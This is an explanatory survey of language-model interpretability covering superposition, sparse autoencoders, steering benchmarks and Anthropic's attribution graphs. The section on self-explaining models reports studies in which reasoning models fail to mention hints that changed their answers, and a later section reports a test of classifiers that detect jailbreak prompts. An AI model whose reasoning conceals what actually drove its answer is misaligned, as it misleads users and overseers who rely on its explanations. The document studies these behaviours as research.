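# Three Routes to Interpretable Language Models: Analysis After Training, Training for Interpretability, and Interpretability by Construction

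## Three ways to make a language model understandable

Interpretability is the study of how to explain machine-learning models in terms people can understand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are unusually hard to explain because nobody wrote the rules they follow. Developers choose an architecture and a body of text, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the text well. Someone who has the weights can inspect every one and trace every calculation, yet still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

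Researchers have tried to make language models understandable in three ways. Some analyse a model after training. Some change the training so that the model is easier to interpret. Others build models in which every output has to pass through parts a person can inspect. To compare these approaches, we need to know something about what happens inside an ordinary model and what would make an explanation of it true.

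### From tokens to a next-token loss

Today's language models are mostly transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation step by step. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table. Each vector is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total for a token at a given layer is its hidden state.

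Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, multiplies their hidden states by a matrix, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the token's hidden state. The feed-forward block multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neurons. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

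After the last layer, a matrix turns the hidden state into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For three candidates with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the first candidate came next and 2.41 if the third did. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over an enormous amount of text, and this loss doesn't depend on whether the model's internal computation is easy to understand.

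Each head and feed-forward block adds its output to the hidden state, so the logits are a sum of contributions from these parts and the starting vector, though normalisation steps complicate this a little. We can therefore calculate how much a particular block raised the score of "Paris". But knowing that block 14 added 3.1 explains very little until we also know what the block was responding to.

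### Why the neurons are hard to read

Looking for meaning in single neurons mostly fails in language models, although some neurons in image models respond cleanly to, say, curves. Neurons are a natural place to look because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which favors lining up meaningful properties with single neurons during training. But one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post, cites a result in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2 percent, captured more than half of the variance in their neuron's activity. A better explainer would presumably raise that share, but no explainer can find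 a short description of a neuron that has no single meaning.

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It holds that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, where a feature is a direction or unit that responds to one recognisable property of the text. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

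An example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows why rarity matters. Two features, each either 0 or 1, have to share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. We can recover the first feature as h when h is positive, and the second as −h when h is negative. This works whenever at most one feature is on. It fails when both are on, because h is then 0, just as it is when both are off. If each feature is on independently with probability p, both are on with probability p², and each time this produces two errors, so the expected error is 2p². Storing the first feature perfectly and always reading the second as off would give an expected error of p. Sharing therefore gives a lower expected error whenever p is below one half, and for features that are on 1 percent of the time the error is fifty times lower.

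Most properties of text are rare in this way. Few passages are in French, and few mention a dog. Packing can therefore greatly improve a model's predictions of text, but it also causes interference, meaning that an active feature makes the ones it overlaps with look slightly active too. Shi and colleagues also show that the best linear readout of h never accounts for more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, although the nonlinear readout is nearly perfect. A poor score from a linear probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing.

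Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though people often treat them as proof. If two features each have their own neuron and we rotate the feature directions by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet the features remain at right angles and do not overlap. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in real models comes from overlap and how much from causes like this. The best evidence from full-sized models concerns the output end. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found strong superposition in four families of open language models, which have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. However, its analysis treats tokens as the features and examines the final matrix, not the middle layers.

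If the hypothesis holds in those layers as well, the readable units of a language model are overlapping, unlabelled directions that outnumber its neurons. Researchers then have to find these directions after training, train the model so that they overlap less, or build it with different units.

### What each route settles before training

In post-hoc analysis, developers train a model for the lowest loss they can get, and an analyst then explains the model without changing it. Training-time augmentation starts from an otherwise ordinary model and adds something to make it easier to understand: an extra term in the loss, a constraint on the weights, or a fine-tuning step, which further trains a model that already works. A model that is interpretable by construction uses a different computation from the start, one in which every output has to pass through parts that a person can inspect.

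A formula from Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, makes the difference fairly exact. They write interpretable training as a search through a class of models F for the model f that minimises

average loss(f) + C × interpretability penalty(f), subject to an interpretability constraint on f.

Post-hoc analysis sets C to zero and drops the constraint. Training-time augmentation keeps F as the class of ordinary transformers and makes use of the penalty or the constraint. Construction changes F. (Rudin and colleagues count the choice of model form as one more constraint, which is reasonable mathematically. For someone reading the model it makes a large difference, because a penalty only encourages a property and the form guarantees it.)

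*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the main computational linguistics conference, ACL, divides methods into two categories, post-hoc and intrinsic, instead of three. It counts a method as intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the critical computation path, so that changing them directly changes the output. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features, does not qualify because it works on a copy of the hidden state and the model runs without it.

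The test is good but broad. It classifies CoCoMix as intrinsic, because CoCoMix trains a model to predict concepts alongside the next token and mixes those predictions back into its hidden states. It also includes transformers trained with most of their connections removed, and ordinary pretrained models that researchers convert and fine-tune into "B-cos" models, whose weights line up more closely with the evidence in the input. In CoCoMix, the concepts are on the path to the output, but an ordinary hidden state also carries information around them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such hybrids blur the line, and classify them as intrinsic designs that give up some structural fidelity in exchange for capability. A sparse transformer has no labelled parts until an analyst looks for them. The three-way division is meant to distinguish models whose concepts are merely on the path to the output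 from models whose concepts are the only path, which is a stronger property.

Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, comes closer to a three-way division, sorting methods by where concepts enter: in the training objective, in the architecture, while the model runs, or afterwards. Shani's table lists CoCoMix under the objective, but the paper's introduction mentions it among architectures, so the border between the two is fuzzy. The trade-offs Shani describes are clearer. Changing the objective is comparatively easy but leaves the architecture opaque. Changing the architecture makes concepts directly editable but is more invasive. Analysis afterwards requires no commitment but gives the weakest guarantee that what the analyst found is really there. This is partly because sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points recover only partly overlapping sets of features.

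### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the computation that produced the output, whether or not people find it plausible. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that false but persuasive explanations are the main danger, because they give people unfounded confidence in the model.

An explanation of a model's output can be convincing but wrong. In an invented example, a model that sorts product reviews gives "The kettle is great, honestly" a 90 percent chance of being positive. Almost anyone would attribute this to the word "great" rather than "honestly". But deleting only "great" lowers the probability to 86 percent, while deleting only "honestly" lowers it to 35 percent. Through some quirk of its training reviews, the model has come to rely on "honestly" as the sign of a satisfied customer.

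This kind of test, removing or freezing a part to see what changes, is called ablation. Researchers can apply it to the input or to the inside of the model. For example, they can set a neuron, an attention head or a feature to zero, or hold it at its average value, and see how the logits change.

Deletion tests can also mislead. Suppose a review contains both "great" and "excellent", and either is enough for a positive verdict. Deleting either word alone leaves the probability unchanged, which is usually taken to mean that the word had no influence, even though both did. Deleting words also produces broken sentences of a kind that is rare in the model's training data. If the probability then drops, the word may have mattered, or the model may be behaving erratically on strange input. Madsen and colleagues call this the common difficulty with deletion tests.

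Shi and colleagues grade the evidence for a feature on six levels, which can be used to judge any of the three routes. At the first level, some decoder extracts the property from the hidden state better than guessing. At the second, a decoder of a specified kind recovers it accurately, and at the third, the analyst has identified the feature's actual direction. At the fourth, the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the hidden state. At the fifth, intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and at the sixth, the whole account predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. Meeting one level doesn't automatically imply meeting those below it. A successful probe supplies evidence only for the first or second level, but "the model uses a French feature here" is a claim at the fifth.

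### The case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. The explanations she criticizes are second models that imitate the original. She reasons that a perfect imitation could replace the original, so if anyone still needs the original, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and the user can't tell which ones.

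An imitation of a model can match its outputs and still misdescribe how the model computes them. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear imitation of it that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that race correlates with both age and criminal history, so an imitation can use race to reproduce the predictions of a model that does not use it.

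Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. On data from a Florida county, a list of three if-then rules using age, sex and prior offences predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from people who could read the models and correct the data. On this basis, Rudin suggests a mandate that nobody deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Rudin acknowledges that interpretability constraints can make the optimisation computationally hard, and that specialists have to work out what "interpretable" should mean in their field.

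The evidence that interpretability need not reduce accuracy may not carry over to language, because it comes mostly from tables, in which every column means something. Rudin and colleagues treat text, images and sound separately, as raw data in which a single word or pixel is of little use alone and neural networks have the advantage. Their examples of interpretable networks that lose no accuracy come from computer vision. The proposed mandate applies only where an equally good interpretable model exists, and whether one exists for general-purpose language modeling is disputed.

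The point about fidelity applies better here, though in a different form. Tracing a model's internal computation does not involve fitting a second model to its outputs, and a partial account can be right about the part it covers. But the tools for such tracing often substitute an approximation. Gao and colleagues count the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, the part of the hidden state that the features fail to reproduce, among the basic limits of post-hoc work. Rudin's objection then becomes a question of how large this error is and what it contains.

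The main argument for analysis after training is that it applies to the models people already use. Madsen and colleagues observe that companies mostly take a capable general-purpose model and think about interpretability later, and that few have the staff to build a custom one. Researchers work on predictive performance first, so designers of interpretable models keep having to catch up. A method that works on any transformer can be applied to the next one as soon as it is released. Building a less capable transparent model, by contrast, doesn't explain why a bank's opaque model refused a loan. Gao and colleagues, who favour intrinsic designs, concede that researchers have tested most of them only at small or moderate scale.

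Models designed to be readable can also mislead. Madsen and colleagues give the example of attention in older recurrent networks. The attention weights are easy to read as a ranking of the input words, but they apply to internal representations in which the network has already mixed the words together, so a large weight at one word's position may reflect another word. They consider the record of post-hoc methods no better. Different methods for scoring the importance of words disagree with one another, and probes for linguistic properties have done about as well on untrained networks as on trained ones, which suggests that some probes' scores reflected what the probes themselves learned rather than what the network had learned.

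### Paradigms in between

Madsen and colleagues conclude that each camp is partly right. They argue that a model can't be expected to be explainable if nobody designed it to be, but that general-purpose models are too useful to give up. They describe three emerging paradigms that keep the general-purpose model and train it with explanation in mind.

In the first, "learn to faithfully explain", an explanation method stays outside the model, and developers optimise the model so that the method's results become faithful. A known failure can occur when two networks are trained together, one to pick out the important words and the other to predict from those words alone. The first can learn to pick "the" for positive reviews and "a" for negative ones. The second can then predict very accurately, but the chosen words don't explain why a review is positive or negative. Training the networks separately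 prevents this, although the explanations may still fail on unfamiliar inputs.

The "faithfulness measurable" paradigm addresses the broken-sentence problem. Developers train the model on partial inputs so that text with missing words becomes normal for it, and a deletion test then measures how much the model relied on the deleted words. Developers can then search for the explanation that scores best on this test. Researchers have done this with the standard models RoBERTa and GPT-2 without changing the architecture. Both of these paradigms are forms of training-time augmentation.

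The remaining approach is the self-explaining model, which gives its answer and its reasons together, as any chatbot will when asked. Madsen and colleagues consider it the riskiest. Models learn to explain themselves from examples written by people, who can't see how the models work, so training favours explanations that sound right.

Since then developers have trained models to write out long reasoning before they answer, but the evidence is against treating that text as the explanation for the answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint towards some answer to the question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) recalls a 2025 study by Anthropic in which reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did so as little as 25 percent of the time for some kinds of hint. It also cites work that probed models'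 activations and found that the models settled on an answer early but continued to write out reasoning. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93 percent of its reasoning traces and in none of its final answers, and two other models showed nearly the same gap, so what a user learns depends heavily on which text the user sees. The measurement is also unreliable, since two automatic judges in that study put overall faithfulness at 69.7 and 82.6 percent. Even a trace that mentions the hint doesn't explain how the hint changed the answer, because the trace is itself a series of next-token predictions, each computed through hidden states that the text does not describe.

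## Sparse autoencoders: finding features in a finished model

Many researchers study a model's hidden states directly, and their simplest tool is the probe. To see whether a hidden state h reveals that a text is in French, we record hidden states from French and other passages and train a probe on them, usually of the form

probability of French = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of weights, b is a single number, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also works on new passages, then one weighted sum of the numbers in h is enough to tell that the text is French.

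The model may still not use that information. Suppose one number in h tracks whether the text is French and another tracks accented letters, and only the first affects the later layers. French text is full of accents, so a probe might rely almost entirely on the second number and be right nearly every time, even though changing that number would not affect the output.

A direction can detect a concept very well and still be nearly useless for changing what a model writes. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 500 concepts. The probes scored 0.940 at recognising them, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. When the researchers added each probe's direction to the hidden states to make the model write about the concept, the average score was 0.098 out of 2. This low score doesn't prove that the models ignore these concepts.

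A probe also needs labelled examples, so it can only find what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders need no labels.

### The equations, with a small example

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state h into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

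Each number in z is the activity of one feature, and each column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The reconstruction ĥ is therefore a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's activity, plus a constant. The list z is often 16 to 64 times as long as h. Training adjusts the two matrices and the two b terms to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much reconstruction error we accept in exchange for less feature activity. Top-k SAEs drop the penalty, keep the k largest entries of z, and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and set activations below it to zero.

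In an invented example, hidden states have two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for legal text, and (0.6, 0.8) for French court rulings. The encoder takes the dot product of the hidden state h with each direction and has no bias term. For h = (1.3, 1.5), the three activities are 1.3, 1.5 and 1.98. A top-k SAE with k = 1 keeps only the largest, so the reconstruction is ĥ = 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.188, 1.584). The error is (0.112, −0.084). Its squared length is about 0.02, compared with 3.94 for h, so this one feature accounts for more than 99 percent of the squared length of h.

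We could also describe h as 1.3 units of French plus 1.5 units of legal text, with no error. With λ = 0.1, the training loss is 0.020 + 0.198 = 0.218 for the single feature and 0.280 for the pair, so the single feature has the lower loss. With λ = 0.01, the losses are 0.039 and 0.028, so the pair has the lower loss. The analyst's choice of λ therefore determines whether the same hidden state is described as "a French court ruling" or as "French" and "legal".

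### Labelling and steering

Training a sparse autoencoder often produces tens of thousands of features, identified only by number, so researchers have a language model label them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) follow a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For each feature, they give GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages that activate it most strongly and ask for a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then reads the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The label's score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

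Such a score says how well the label predicts when a feature is active. It says nothing about what the feature does to the output, and for that researchers turn to steering, which sets a feature's activity by hand while the model runs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, spell out the method that Anthropic used in 2024. First compute the leftover term e = h − ĥ. Then replace the activity of the chosen feature with a fixed value α, decode, and add e back. Everything else cancels, so the new hidden state is

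h + (α − z_f) d_f,

where z_f is the feature's old activity and d_f its direction. In the example, doubling the court-ruling feature from 1.98 to 3.96 moves h from (1.3, 1.5) to about (2.49, 3.08). Steering with an SAE thus amounts to pushing the hidden state along one direction, and other methods can supply directions too.

### Anthropic's early results

SAEs became popular through work at Anthropic. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used one to split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, including features for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. In a blind comparison, a human rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Similar features appeared in other models, and SAEs with more features divided the same behaviour more finely. The team thought the next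 main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science.

In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to about 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held its activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The public could briefly talk to a version of Claude altered this way. This is better evidence than a successful probe because it comes from an intervention, but it concerns one striking feature out of millions. OpenAI also trained SAEs on GPT-4. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, which outside researchers could use to check how typical the bridge feature was.

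### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE uncovers the features a model really has, then training it twice should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Features are numbered arbitrarily, so they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the encoder's weights and once with the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle).

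Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30 percent of them. With 32,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M, two SAEs shared 42 percent, and even across nine seeds, about 35 percent of the features in an SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of the missing features were readable, so any single SAE misses features that a person could understand. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87, but the feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to fragments of words.

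Smaller dictionaries and longer training gave more overlap, and ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable than the newer top-k kind. This may partly explain why the features in Anthropic's small early dictionaries looked so universal. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to break up hidden states rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

Later work makes the instability look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to surface details, such as a particular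 fragment of a word. Switching off the unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers switched off four times as many of them as stable ones.

The unstable features pointed in different directions from seed to seed, but together they covered much the same region of the space, as two people might draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper. Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed hidden states almost as well as an ordinary SAE and stayed competitive on standard tests. This largely solves the reproducibility problem on GPT-2, though it requires training several SAEs instead of one, and the model may not use a feature even if it is reproducible.

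### Comparison with random directions

Good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial hidden states built from 3,200 known directions. Each state had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of the directions, some of which were far more common than others. They trained four kinds of SAE with the right dictionary size and the right number of active features. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, which would usually count as fairly good, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth, the top-k SAE, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the directions they recovered were among the most common. When Korznikov and colleagues made all directions equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9 percent, but BatchTopK, a close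 relative, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while still explaining about 67 percent of the variance.

They then compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, where the true features are unknown. One version kept its decoder directions frozen at random values, and another kept its encoder frozen. The third, "soft-frozen" version could adjust its decoder directions, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, the ordinary SAEs should score much higher than the restricted ones.

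The trained SAE did not clearly outperform the soft-frozen version. With 160 active features, a trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85 percent of the variance and the soft-frozen one explained 79 percent. For BatchTopK, labels scored 0.90 with the trained SAE and 0.88 with the soft-frozen one. In a test of causal editing, which changes one fact about a city, such as its country, while leaving others alone, the trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 at the denser settings, and the soft-frozen one reached 0.78.

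The fully frozen versions did worse, with explained variance of about 0.6 and editing scores of 0.57 to 0.63. They were competitive only in sparse probing, which tests how well a single feature detects a concept such as sentiment. On that test, a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen random decoder matched the trained one at 0.70. With more than 70,000 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

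The comparison shows that several standard tests can't distinguish between an SAE that moved far from its random start and one that barely moved. It doesn't show that SAE features are no better than random ones. Training can still account for 36 percent of the squared length of a direction whose cosine similarity to its starting point is 0.8, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder could learn freely. Korznikov and colleagues describe the result as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs, and suggest that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE should first show that it clearly beats these baselines.

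### Steering against simpler methods

AxBench tested whether SAE features can do anything that simpler methods can't. Wu and colleagues compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For detection, each method had to recognise passages that contained the concept. For steering, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its response. Another language model then gave the response 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a single zero makes it zero, and scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

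| Method | Detection (guessing = 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

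Asking the model to mention the concept worked more than five times as well as steering with an SAE feature. Difference in means, which subtracts the average hidden state on text without the concept from the average on text with it, also beat SAEs on both tasks and doesn't need a large training run.

AxBench took its concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features on the website Neuronpedia. If a language model had mislabelled a feature, the feature scored poorly because it was tested on a concept it didn't represent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE scores partly reflect poor labels. Choosing the feature with labelled examples instead raised detection to 0.917 but did not improve steering, so poor labels can't be the whole explanation for the SAEs' low scores.

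*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to certain text, from output features, which make certain words more likely. Few features do both. Amplifying a feature that responds to the word "primary" made the model write "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". Amplifying one whose direction raises the score of "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Input features are more common in the early layers, and output features in the late ones. Labelling procedures use the text that activates a feature, so they are good at describing input features, which are the wrong kind for steering.

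Arad and colleagues address this by amplifying each feature once on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and keeping it only if the words it should promote become more likely. On Gemma 2 9B, this brought the AxBench scores to 0.546 and 0.470 in the two layers, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original benchmark, where LoRA scored about 0.6 and prompting about 1.07. They report a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it isn't due to the filter, since their unfiltered scores were already 0.293 and 0.387. The filter also removes features that steer badly, so the higher averages cover fewer concepts than the scores they are compared with.

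Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums. They matched features to these tags, kept the 50 best matches that also passed a version of Arad and colleagues' filter, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, SAE steering with these selected features reached LoRA's level in AxBench but remained below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend the method for products, and describe steering as a controlled way of damaging a model. They consider it useful in research, where a successful intervention confirms that a label is right.

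Choosing which features to steer with is still an open problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores does not give the best steering, and that features pointing in a similar direction to a probe tend to steer about equally well. Steering a concept that an SAE has split into several features may require all of them.

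### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had worked extensively on SAEs, and in 2025 it looked for a practical task on which SAEs would perform at least nearly as well as simpler methods. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose to test them on detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because a classifier built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn coincidences in the training data, and so should handle unfamiliar prompts better.

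Researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were absent from the training set. A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used one SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

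SAEs did help in one way, by exposing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets, which the team then removed. Removing them probably helped the linear probe as well. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs can catch such flaws about as well. Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They thought the field had put too much effort into SAEs, though they still expected them to help in exploring puzzling behaviour.

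Sam Marks, a researcher who had used SAE features to correct classifiers, objected that the result counts against the idea that classifiers should depend on a few sensible concepts, not against SAEs. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not yield classifiers that generalise better than a linear probe. Another commenter added that a model's own concept of harm may differ slightly from the dataset's. An SAE that had found the model's concept would then do worse than the probe in this experiment, although it would be a better guide to what the model does next.

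The DeepMind researchers replied that this was only one of several failures behind their decision. They would have accepted a close second place, but the wide gap suggested that the SAE had not found the relevant concept, or that the model has no such concept. They argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, convincing uses should not be so hard to find.

Marks thinks sparse autoencoders are most promising where suitable labelled data doesn't exist. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender, because the two go together in all its training data. A person can read the feature labels and switch off the features about gender, without any examples that separate gender from profession. A linear probe would need such examples. Marks concedes that in the case he tested, deleting gendered words also worked well. This doesn't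 refute his argument, but the argument still needs a demonstration on a harder problem.

Developers have also tried to fix particular defects, such as absorption. For example, a feature for words that begin with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a separate feature for "lion" already covers it, so the label "begins with L" has hidden exceptions. Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the hidden state without the rest. Smith and colleagues considered them promising, but in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, the Matryoshka SAE was among those that recovered less than a tenth of the true directions.

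### What the method saves and what it leaves out

The main advantage of SAEs is that they don't require retraining the language model or reduce its capability. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Each SAE provides a dictionary for only one layer, and a large model has dozens, but the compute is still a tiny fraction of what training the model takes. Others can reuse the features, as in CoCoMix, which trains a new model to predict them.

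At 85 percent explained variance, the leftover term contains 15 percent of the variation in the hidden states, and it isn't just noise. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the full hidden state, the probes were significantly worse at detecting harmful requests among unfamiliar prompts, so some of the information they needed was in the leftover. Steering hides this loss because it adds the leftover back, so the model can still use it. An explanation of the model in terms of its features must either omit the leftover or include something that nobody has explained.

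An SAE also describes only one place in the model at a time. It can show that a feature is active, but not which earlier features activated it. To trace those connections, researchers used transcoders, which approximate the computation of a feed-forward block instead of reconstructing a single hidden state.

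## Attribution graphs: tracing how a finished model reaches an answer

In March 2025 a team at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes a way to trace which features activate which others between a prompt and an answer. The result is called an attribution graph. Its nodes are features, prompt tokens and candidate next tokens, and its arrows show how much one node affects another. The team developed the method on a small 18-layer transformer, then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in a companion study.

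The best-known Haiku example is a two-step question. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. It could have memorised that pairing or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to raise the score of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. So the model was using an intermediate step, Texas, that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

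### Standing in for the feed-forward blocks

SAEs are awkward for this kind of tracing. If we train one SAE on the hidden state before a feed-forward block (MLP) and another on the hidden state after it, thousands of neurons lie between the two sets of features. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function, so the effect of one feature on another depends on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the block, using a small number of active features to predict what the block will add to the hidden state that enters it.

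Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer's block and every later one. If x^ℓ is the hidden state that enters block ℓ, then the feature activities a^ℓ and the predicted output ŷ^ℓ are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ.

Training minimises the squared error, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty applies tanh, a function that levels off, to each feature's activity. A very active feature therefore adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty roughly counts the active features.

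Letting features write to many layers shortens the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven steps in which every feature was about Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged the chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read. But the longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another from layer to layer, and if the original model does the same, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

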